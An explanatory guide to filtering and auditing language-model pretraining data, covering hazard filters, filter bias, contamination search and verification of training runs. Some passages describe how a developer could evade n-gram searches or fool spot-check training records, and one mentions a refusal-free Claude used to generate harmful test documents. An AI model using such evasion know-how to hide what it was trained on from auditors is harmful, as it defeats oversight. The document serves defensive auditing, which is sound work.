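The team had no labelled documents, so it generated a test set with Claude. A version of Claude without the usual refusals produced the harmful documents by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Claude produced the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one scored 0.94. The team used the fine-tuned classifier for the full corpus because running Sonnet on everything would have cost too much.

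They then pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, keeping the number of training examples equal. Adding name matching to the fine-tuned classifier did not consistently help. Adding the prompted classifier, which had the best test score, as a second step produced the worst filter, and the resulting models did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test set.

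The threshold set the balance between safety and usefulness, and overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. At the chosen threshold, 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, prose and code did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

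This is good evidence that a filter can reduce hazardous knowledge with little downside, but it doesn't show that the model lacks such knowledge, because two-thirds of the advantage remained. Some of that may come from documents the filter missed, and some from general science that helps a model eliminate wrong answers. To separate the two, someone would have to sample the retained text. Chen and colleagues report that the flagged documents they read matched the target, but they don't report checking documents that the classifier passed.

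### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole page, even when only one paragraph is about the filtered topic. Rathi and Radford measured how common such pages are in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web text. About 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a small share of medical tokens, which a document filter would probably have let through. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical.

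They therefore trained a classifier to judge individual tokens. To get labels, they found 600 internal features of an existing language model that respond to medical topics, and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that the label covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce these labels using less compute. In one version of the filter, called loss masking, the model being pretrained could still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. The other version, called removal, also replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

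Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. A 30-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well with a thirtieth of the training compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and removing tokens caused one of more than 7,000-fold. Both effects grew with model size. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse in science subjects outside biology.

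The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because the models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, and the comparison seems to extend the unfiltered trend well below the smallest model. The gap between the two methods is more certain than the exact number. Part of that gap reflects where the team set each classifier's threshold. But the team also varied the thresholds with 521-million-parameter models, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens, and token filtering consistently did less damage to biology for the same damage to medical prediction.

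*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a later study that also used medicine, found a smaller advantage for token filtering. Filtering made its 521-million-parameter models worse at predicting correct answers to medical questions, with a penalty of 2.61 for token filtering and 1.37 for document filtering. But token filtering also hurt biology more (0.72 against 0.40). The two filters were not adjusted to do equal damage to medicine, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the claim that token filtering is more selective.

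### How much misses and bad labels matter

Even the best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels about 11% of the time. To test the effect of more errors, Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random and trained new models. When the error rate was low, a small increase made the filter much less effective, but further increases mattered progressively less. A slight decline in label quality therefore does the most harm when the classifier is good.

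Coarse labels harmed filtering less than wrong labels did. Token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels filtered only marginally worse than those trained on token labels. A large token classifier trained on a much weaker classifier's labels outperformed that weaker classifier, but a large document classifier trained the same way did not.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied only how much target text the filter missed. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the target, and let a chosen share of it past the filter. The models' Spanish improved quickly when even a small share got through. As an alternative to filtering, they tried confining what the model learned from labelled Spanish to a small set of parameters, which they deleted after training. Unlabelled Spanish mostly affected the same parameters.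 When a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model left after the deletion knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. In a second experiment, on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

The two teams draw different lessons about large models. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, and infer that larger models need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few samples that slip through. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, so the question remains open for much larger ones. Random errors may also be a poor guide to real ones,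 which tend to have a common cause. A filter that misses every target document in one language, for example, could leave a complete textbook in the training data, rather than the scattered fragments left by missing 5% of documents at random.

### Common causes of misses

Misses in languages other than English are easy to overlook because the people who write the word lists and label the test set often work in English. An auditor can begin to estimate recall in each language by translating known target documents and running the translations through the filter.

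Paraphrase is a particular problem for filters that start with a word list. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering biological hazards, gave about 92% of pretraining documents no further check because they contained no more than two listed terms. A plain-language description of a dangerous method could therefore pass without being scored by the classifier. When a filter removes only documents that every step flags, its overall recall is the product of the recall at each step. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, three steps with recall of 70%, 80% and 75% together find only 42% of the relevant documents. A developer who tests only the classifier will overstate the recall of the whole filter.

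Fragments of target text in harmless pages get past document filters when the surrounding text lowers the page's score. To test this, an auditor can paste a target paragraph into harmless pages of different lengths and see how long a page has to be before the filter passes it. The same test would show whether a classifier processes only the beginning of each document.

Wrong or overly simple metadata can hide target material from a filter that relies on it. Shilov and colleagues filtered biology from Wikipedia using the site's automatic topic labels and assigned each article only its highest-scoring topic. An article on a disease might count as medicine and stay, along with the biology in it. When they also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the model became slightly worse at biology, which suggests that those articles had taught it some. An unfiltered model could match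 the first filtered model in biology with about 5% of the original compute, and the second with about 4%. The stricter filter did much more harm to the related sciences, where the compute needed to match the filtered model fell from 93% to 33%.

Planted documents make it easy to test for all these causes, because the auditor knows how many were planted. But they measure recall only for the kinds of document someone thought to plant, and Anthropic's synthetic test set shows how much such documents can differ from real ones. So an auditor still has to read a sample of what the filter kept.

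## Finding what was removed by mistake

Precision measures how often a filter removes harmless documents, but not what those documents were about or who wrote them. If most of the wrongly removed documents are in one dialect or about one branch of medicine, the model ends up with an unintended knowledge gap.

An auditor can look for such gaps in five steps:

1. Keep the removed documents, or a random sample of them, and note which rule removed each one.
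2. Sort them by subject. A clustering program can group documents that share vocabulary, and a person can read a few from each group and name it.
3. Choose the topics, dialects or groups of people to compare, and count the removed and kept documents for each.
4. Work out each group's removal rate and compare the rates.
5. Read a sample of each group's removed documents and count the harmless ones.

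### Comparing removal rates

A group's removal rate is the share of its documents that the filter removed. The ratio of removal rates is one group's rate divided by a reference group's. A ratio of 1 means the filter removed the same share of both groups' documents.

Suppose a filter for sexually explicit pages runs on 10,000 pages that mention women and 10,000 that mention men:

| | Pages mentioning women | Pages mentioning men |
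| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit pages | 500 | 100 |
| Harmless pages | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Explicit pages removed | 450 | 90 |
| Harmless pages removed | 190 | 99 |
| Removal rate, all pages | 640/10,000 = 6.4% | 189/10,000 = 1.9% |
| Removal rate, harmless pages | 190/9,500 = 2% | 99/9,900 = 1% |

Across all pages, the ratio is about 3.4, but even a perfect filter would have a ratio of 5 here, because five times as many of the explicit pages mention women. The ratio among harmless pages is a better measure of mistakes. It is 2, meaning the filter is twice as likely to remove a harmless page if it mentions women. Most published audits give only the ratio across all documents, because working out the ratio among harmless ones requires reading and labelling documents from every group.

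### The audit of C4

The best-known audit of this kind examined C4's "bad words" filter, which removed any document containing a word on a list. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of the corpus with and without the filter. It removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or about 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, probably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

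The team took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some consisted of hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch, so not all of the remaining 69% were removed by mistake.

Dodge and colleagues then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "male". They calculated the pointwise mutual information between each term and removal, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the removal rate among documents containing the term to the overall removal rate. Words for sexual orientation scored highest, above words for race and ethnicity. The team also read a sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those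 mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. On these figures, the list was right more often than not, but it still removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

The most quoted results concern dialect. A classifier trained on tweets and US census data estimated which variety of English each document was in. The word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, which are 6.8 and 5.2 times the 6.2% removed in White-aligned English. Nobody read a sample from each dialect, so these ratios cover obscene documents as well as any removed by mistake.

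The word list also explains only part of the shortage. By a later count, documents in African American English made up just 0.11% of C4 before the word list ran and about 0.08% afterwards. Earlier rules may have removed more of these documents, including one that rejected any page with less than a 99% probability of being English, but the comparison starts after those rules had run. An auditor who wants the full removal rate has to compare against the unfiltered crawl.

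### Sixteen filters and African American Language

That later count comes from *Data Caricatures*, by Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), who also tested whether newer filters, which rely on trained models instead of word lists, treat the dialect any better. They call it African American Language. They used the same dialect classifier to pick 235,490 documents in the dialect from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web corpus, and an equal number in White Mainstream English. They ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on both sets, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had been built with Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little of the dialect.

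Deas and colleagues compared the filters' average scores, not removal rates. The result therefore shows the direction of the effect but not its size, which would depend on where a developer set the threshold.

The dialect classifier raises a more serious doubt. Three native speakers checked about a thousand of the C4 texts it had selected. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms or names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne. The filter test used documents with a probability of at least 0.8. If those resembled the C4 texts, most contained no identifiable dialect, and a filter that gave lists of search terms low scores was working as intended. The same problem affects the 42% removal rate in C4. An auditor who compares dialects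 should have speakers check the labels before trusting the ratio.

Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on hip hop lyrics, tweets and transcripts of natural conversation. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the lyrics or tweets. But such transcripts are scarce online, so the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

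Removal rates also don't measure the quality of the remaining text. In the filtered version of C4, the native speakers thought that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others were company social-media posts imitating the dialect. The word list also changed how common some grammatical features were. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering with the list and much less common afterwards.

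### Comparing harm filters

Two filters that both claim to remove harmful text can remove different text about different people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl. They matched the names in each sample to a database of 10.8 million people, which gave them each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. Here are their figures for Western men and women, with the ratio added:

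| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Ratio, women to men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.8 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 1.2 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.0 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 4.2 |
| Quality: similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 0.8 |
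| Quality: similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 0.7 |

All five harm filters removed a larger share of the women, and both quality filters removed a larger share of the men. The table also shows why an auditor should publish the rates along with the ratio. Profanity-check has the most extreme ratio, but it removed so little that the balance between men and women hardly changed. The OpenWebText filter has a ratio much closer to 1, yet it increased mentions of women relative to mentions of men by about a fifth.

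Some of the gap in the harm filters comes from text they are meant to remove. Among Western women, the most common occupation in the removed text was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations before filtering. For men, the occupations in the removed text were much the same as in the whole sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but it does reduce the number of women in the corpus.

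The harm filters overlapped surprisingly little. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The HateBase list targets racism and misogyny, but its most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", so it would also flag a lot of history and biography. The quality filters could not replace the harm filters, because they kept most of the sentences those had flagged. These differences are another reason for developers to record which filter they used.

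In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students decided whether they would remove each sentence, rather than rating how toxic it was, and could describe the harm that might come from keeping it and from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. That figure doesn't estimate the filters' precision on ordinary web text, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Still, the questions suit an audit of wrong removals well, since they make the annotator consider the harm from both kinds of mistake.

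The same study found that the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, a ratio of 1.6. Three guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs, had similar ratios. Text about transgender people may therefore be scarce in pretraining data and then blocked when the model is used. But these percentages cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they are much higher than the removal rates for ordinary text would be, and the ratio might also differ.

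### How a filter changed DALL·E 2's pictures

None of these audits trained a model to see whether the missing text made a difference. OpenAI did this with images while developing its text-to-image model DALL·E 2. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company wanted to keep violent and sexual images out of the training data, so it set its filter to favour recall over precision. It reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget.

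To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifier may have been biased.

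OpenAI measured the shift by counting how often certain words appeared in the captions, which the filter did not use, before and after filtering. The count took a few minutes, even with hundreds of millions of images. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. Relative to "man", "woman" had become only about 9% rarer, which seems a small change to have shifted the model's images from mostly men to nearly all men. But the counts cover the whole dataset, and the loss may have been greater among the kinds of pictures the model drew on for this prompt.

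OpenAI corrected the shift by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its simplified example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining images then show cats, so counting every dog image twice restores the balance.

In real data, nobody can list every category that a filter has disturbed. OpenAI therefore trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image *x* is

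*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered set and a third of the filtered one, so a dog picture gets a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5. A cat picture gets (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75, half as much as a dog. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would learn broad categories and not the filter's exact rule.

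With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed a bias. The method was meant only to match the unfiltered model, so it left the original preference for male executives in place. Weighting also cannot restore a type of image that the filter removed completely.

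The filter had removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledges that most of those images did not break its content policy. For the next version, the company relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, it did this to enlarge the training set and to reduce the bias against generating women, who were over-represented among the filtered images.

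### Filtering a viewpoint on purpose

Sometimes a developer intends the uneven removal. The Latvian company Tilde built TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe filtering the Russian text more strictly than text in any other language. For every language, they first removed websites on lists of known propaganda and disinformation sources, a step that EU sanctions partly required. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian data, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

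Bergmanis and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is deliberate manipulation. A pro-Russian network of more than 190 websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into the training data of language models. The second is Russian law, under which public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison and publishing about LGBT rights is restricted. They argue that the state has silenced other views on these subjects, so Russian web text about them is one-sided, and a model trained on it would absorb the official view as if it were common opinion. They say the other languages in their corpus come from places where people can disagree in public.

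One objection is that the filter also imposes a viewpoint. It removes text by subject, whatever the opinion, so it would delete an exiled journalist's report on the war along with the state's version. It would also delete what gay Russian speakers have written about their own lives, which the law already suppresses. The model then has to learn about these subjects mainly from text in other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues concede that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They have not tested the model for political bias and could not afford to train a comparison model without the filter, so there is no evidence yet that the filter reduced propaganda in the model's answers.

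The argument for removing sites built to manipulate models is strong, but deleting whole subjects is harder to justify without knowing what was in them. Removing the exile's report is a mistake if the aim is to remove state propaganda, but correct if the aim is to remove any Russian text about the war. Sampling a few hundred documents from the deleted topics and labelling the opinion each expresses would show how much dissent was removed along with the propaganda.

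### What honouring opt-outs costs

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Text removed for this reason is mostly harmless and often good, so the main question is what the model loses without it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered FineWeb-Edu to remove every site that was blocking AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the dataset's tokens. News, science and health sites lost the most documents.

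The team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of each version. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% and the model trained without the opted-out data averaged 42.8%. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference (42.6%), even on questions about recent or political facts.

This is probably because other sites republish or quote the news. Before the opt-outs, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* article, and afterwards 0.267% did, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. A developer can therefore honour every opt-out and still train on much of the opted-out text.

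Specialist knowledge declined more. The model trained without the opted-out text did worse on facts usually found in tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead a model. To test individual subjects, Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the opted-out text on one subject. Adding medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public-health and scientific claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news or science sites brought no consistent benefit.

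These medical gains are small, and scores on individual tests were noisy. On one test of common-sense reasoning, the model trained on less data scored more than five points higher for no apparent reason. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, adding the medical text did not improve the biomedical score. A loss in medicine is plausible because so much of the opted-out medical text came from a few large publishers, but a developer should repeat the comparison before relying on the size of that loss. Fan and colleagues also warn that models this small memorise little and can't be tested properly on mathematical or scientific reasoning. A larger model might lose more by honouring the same opt-outs.

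## Checking that the material was absent from the training run

An auditor can estimate how much target material a filter missed by reading a sample of the retained text. The sample can't show whether one particular document got through, or what the developer did with the corpus afterwards. Three questions remain, best taken in order. Is the material anywhere in the corpus that the developer disclosed? Did the developer train on that corpus and nothing else? If the corpus is secret, what can an auditor show from the model alone?

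### Searching a disclosed corpus

Auditors usually look for a text by n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The auditor takes every n-gram in the text, including overlapping ones, and checks whether it occurs anywhere in the corpus. With *n* = 13, a 100-word passage gives 88 runs of words to look up, and many auditors flag the passage if even one matches.

A short search window flags stock phrases, while a long one misses copies with small changes. For example, replacing the thirteenth word of a 25-word question leaves only 12 unchanged words on either side, so a 13-word search no longer finds the question.

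Scanning trillions of tokens afresh for every run would take far too long, so auditors build an index first. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For a corpus consisting only of "to be or not to be", it looks like this:

| Entry | Position of first word | Text from that position on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
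| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

Sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other. The last two entries begin with "to be", so the phrase occurs twice, at words 5 and 1. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle entry of the list, works out which half the phrase would be in, and repeats with that half. Even for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 rounds.

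In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built an index of this kind for RedPajama, an open corpus of that size. Building it took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. The index needs 7 bytes per token (2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the sorted list), or about 10 terabytes, and it can stay on disk. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. At 7 bytes per token, Olmo 3's pretraining mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens would need about 42 terabytes of storage, which many university departments could afford. Infini-gram can also find documents that combine several phrases, such as any of five names for a pathogen together with any of ten laboratory techniques. This catches some rewordings that a search for one long phrase would miss.

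A suffix array includes the corpus, so a developer who won't publish the text can't publish the index either. A Bloom filter is smaller and doesn't contain the text. It starts as a row of *m* bits, all set to 0. For each n-gram in the corpus, the developer runs *k* hash functions, each of which turns the n-gram into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a phrase, an auditor runs the same functions on it and checks the bits at the resulting positions.

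If any of those bits is 0, the developer never added the phrase, because adding it would have set the bit to 1 and nothing ever sets a bit back to 0. If all of them are 1, the phrase is probably in the corpus, but other phrases may have set those bits between them. After the developer has added *N* items, the chance of such a false positive is approximately

*p* ≈ (1 − e^(−*kN*/*m*))^*k*.

With 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, *kN*/*m* is 0.7, and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. The false-positive rate is therefore about 0.503^7, or 0.8%. If an auditor looks up 100 runs from a passage that is not in the corpus, the chance of at least one false match is 56%. But the chance that five given runs in a row all match by accident is about 4 in 100 billion, so a cluster of matches is convincing evidence that the text is in the corpus.

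*Data Portraits*, a 2023 paper by Marc Marone and Benjamin Van Durme, proposed that developers publish Bloom filters of their training data so that outsiders can query it. A "not found" result is certain, but only for the exact string. Changing one letter makes the hash functions point to different positions, so the filter will almost certainly return "not found" for the altered text even if the original is in the corpus. The certainty also depends on the developer having added every run of characters in the corpus to the filter, and on the auditor treating capitals and punctuation the same way the developer did.

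### Thirteen-word matching in practice

Most published searches of this kind look for test questions, because a test measures little once models have trained on it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding test it had released in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flaws in the test and leakage into training data.

Thirteen words is a common window, and GPT-3's developers used it. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, looked for 12 tests in four open corpora and counted a test item as found if any 13-word run from it appeared. For nine of the tests, they found under 0.3% of the items in every corpus. These are the other three:

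| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | C4 | OpenWebText |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 3.07% | 11.25% | 3.14% | 5.35% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.64% | 4.91% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 0.64% | 1.39% | 0.37% | 0.58% |

The highest figure, for BoolQ, is probably the least worrying, because the test gives the model the passage anyway and having seen it in pretraining doesn't reveal whether the answer is yes or no. Kim and colleagues could not rule out that matches raised scores on SciQ and MMLU, where the corpus with the most matches also produced the best results.

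The figures near zero also need care, because Kim and colleagues searched a sample of at most one million documents from each corpus. C4 has about 365 million, so they searched less than 0.3% of it. That was enough to compare corpora, which was their purpose, but a test item missing from the sample could easily be in the rest. Showing that an item is absent requires searching the whole corpus. Short questions can also go undetected, since an item of 12 words can't contain a 13-word run.

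Kim and colleagues also measured whether the matches affected their results. Their filter, which selects training documents whose vocabulary resembles that of the tests, raised average scores by 4.13 percentage points in one comparison. Removing the flagged items from the tests barely changed the filter's benefit. Removing the flagged documents from the training data, then selecting and training again, left a gain of 3.40 points. The flagged documents may have contributed the other 0.7 points, but ordinary variation between training runs could produce a difference of that size.

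Marin, an open project to train language models, uses the same window to clean its corpus. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pipeline that combined 152 open datasets, removed duplicates, and then deleted every document that had an exact 13-word match with a test. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the project's initial 25.25 trillion. Held warns that checking labels can't replace searching the text, because a portion of a dataset marked "train" may contain the test questions of an existing benchmark.

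Deleting whole documents is cautious but wrongly removes some of them. Liu and colleagues, who built infini-gram, point out that an identical sentence may be contamination or just an ordinary quotation. A web page that quotes the same encyclopedia article as a test would match the test even if the page's author had never heard of it.

Anyone can look up some results without running a search. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists the contamination rates of many tests in several open corpora, and users can request checks of new ones. It uses a different kind of index, but it also searches for exact matches.

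### Text that a search places outside the corpus

A model can recite text that an exact search does not find in its training data. Liu and colleagues (a different team from the makers of infini-gram) found this when they retrained a model on a purged corpus in which near-copies had been left by accident. They also tested whether a developer could evade such a search on purpose. They picked six texts and built fine-tuning data that shared no run of *n* tokens with them, for any reasonable *n*, for example by cutting a text into overlapping pieces shorter than *n*. Models trained on this data could still complete the chosen texts word for word. The target could even be a text written after the model was pretrained, such as today's blog post. A developer could therefore train a model to recite a text and still say truthfully that no 13-word run of it was in the training data.

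Liu and colleagues don't think a better similarity measure would solve this. A developer must have the whole text to cut it into pieces, so information about the text enters through the way the developer builds the dataset. A search of the finished dataset doesn't examine that process. An auditor who suspects deliberate evasion should ask for the code that prepared the data as well as the data itself.

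It is less clear how much the accidental result matters for hazardous material. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the exact-match version of the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Many of the passages the model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text exists in many slightly different copies, so deleting one version leaves the others. A rare laboratory protocol probably has far fewer copies, so a model is less likely to reproduce it after an exact search has removed them. The bigger danger is that someone has explained the same method in other words, which n-gram matching can't detect.

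A search by meaning can find some rewordings of the material. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues call it too expensive for trillions of tokens, but that depends on the auditor's budget. At roughly four bytes of text per token, Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens come to about 24 terabytes. Processing that much text would take around six months on the eight GPUs that Spiesberger and colleagues used. A large developer with several hundred spare GPUs could do it in a few days, but most outside auditors could not.

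### Connecting the corpus to the training run

Finding no match in a corpus is of little use if the developer trained on different data, which can happen without any dishonesty. Marin downloads datasets from their owners and records which version it took, but doesn't republish them. If an owner later withdraws some of the data, anyone who rebuilds the corpus gets a smaller one. Held gives the example of the Stack v3, a collection of computer code that its publisher updates whenever programmers opt out. An auditor who searched a rebuilt corpus might find no trace of a program that the model had seen.

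An auditor could repeat the entire training run on the disclosed corpus and compare the weights, but this would cost as much as the original. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, offer a cheaper way. Their software keeps a tamper-evident record while the model trains, and repeats a small random selection of the training steps. In each step the model reads one batch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights. The record-keeping works as follows:

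1. Before the step, the software records a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights and of the optimizer state. The optimizer state is a set of running totals that help determine how far each weight moves.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It then computes a pseudo-random number from the record and uses it to decide whether to check the step. The developer has committed to a result by this point, so there is no way to cheat only on steps that will go unchecked.
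4. If the step comes up for checking, the software restores the earlier state, repeats the step with the declared batch, and compares the outcome.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain.

An auditor can later verify the chain without retraining anything, and confirm that the released weights match a fingerprint in it.

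The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute because the software computes one at every step. Liu and Sharma multiply each table of weights by a fixed random table with fewer columns, which gives a much smaller table called a sketch. Changing a few weights always alters the sketch, so a cheat would have to change many weights at once to keep it the same, which is easier to catch in a spot check.

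Call a step false if the developer used a different batch from the one in the record. If the software checks a fraction *p* of steps and every check exposes a false step, then *s* false steps all escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*s*. With *p* = 1%, the rate Liu and Sharma used:

| False steps | Chance that all of them escape |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

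This protects well against a developer who trained on undeclared text throughout the run, but poorly against one who packed the text into a few steps. The models that Kim and colleagues trained read about half a million tokens per step, so ten false steps could hold 5 million tokens, or about 20 long textbooks. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch. A developer could have the software check more steps. If it checked 30% of them, ten false steps would all escape only 3% of the time, but the developer would have to do nearly a third of the training twice.

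The table also assumes that a check always exposes a false step. This is reasonable for undeclared text, because such text would normally change the optimizer state, which the check compares in full. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker against a developer who edits the weights directly and keeps the optimizer state correct. If the developer designs the edit so that the sketch doesn't change, the check compares only one weight, chosen at random. An edit to 1% of the weights would then survive a check 99% of the time, and 500 such edits would all escape with a probability of about 95%. Liu and Sharma tried to fool the sketch in this way on a model with 100 million parameters, and it exposed every altered model. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the sketch would expose every such edit.

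### Asking the record about one text

The most useful feature for an absence claim is the exclusion query, which checks that a given text was not in training. The software records a short hash of every fixed-length run of tokens, in addition to the hash of the whole batch. An auditor can compute the same hashes for a text and look for them in the record. Liu and Sharma's public website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter to make lookups fast.

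If no hash matches, none of the declared batches contained any of those runs. Like any exact search, this can't rule out paraphrases or translations, so the auditor still has to search the corpus for them.

Liu and Sharma also say that exclusion queries can catch a developer who falsely claims to have withheld a text only if the training is fully open, including the data and the procedure. If the developer releases only the weights, their method protects only against undeclared additions, such as test questions. A company that removed weapons biology from its corpus might have commercial or legal reasons not to publish the rest, and the queries then couldn't catch a false claim about the removal.

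The guarantees also depend on several assumptions:

- The developer can't forge or modify the program that writes the record, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make tampering difficult, and describe this as an engineering assumption.
- The starting weights contain no hidden training. The auditor receives a copy of them, but the record can't show how the developer produced them.
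- The training code contains no hidden data. Someone could otherwise put a library of text in the code and leave it out of the declared batches, so the software measures the code's size.
- The developer registers every attempt. A developer who could discard failed attempts in secret could keep trying until no check happened to land on a false step.

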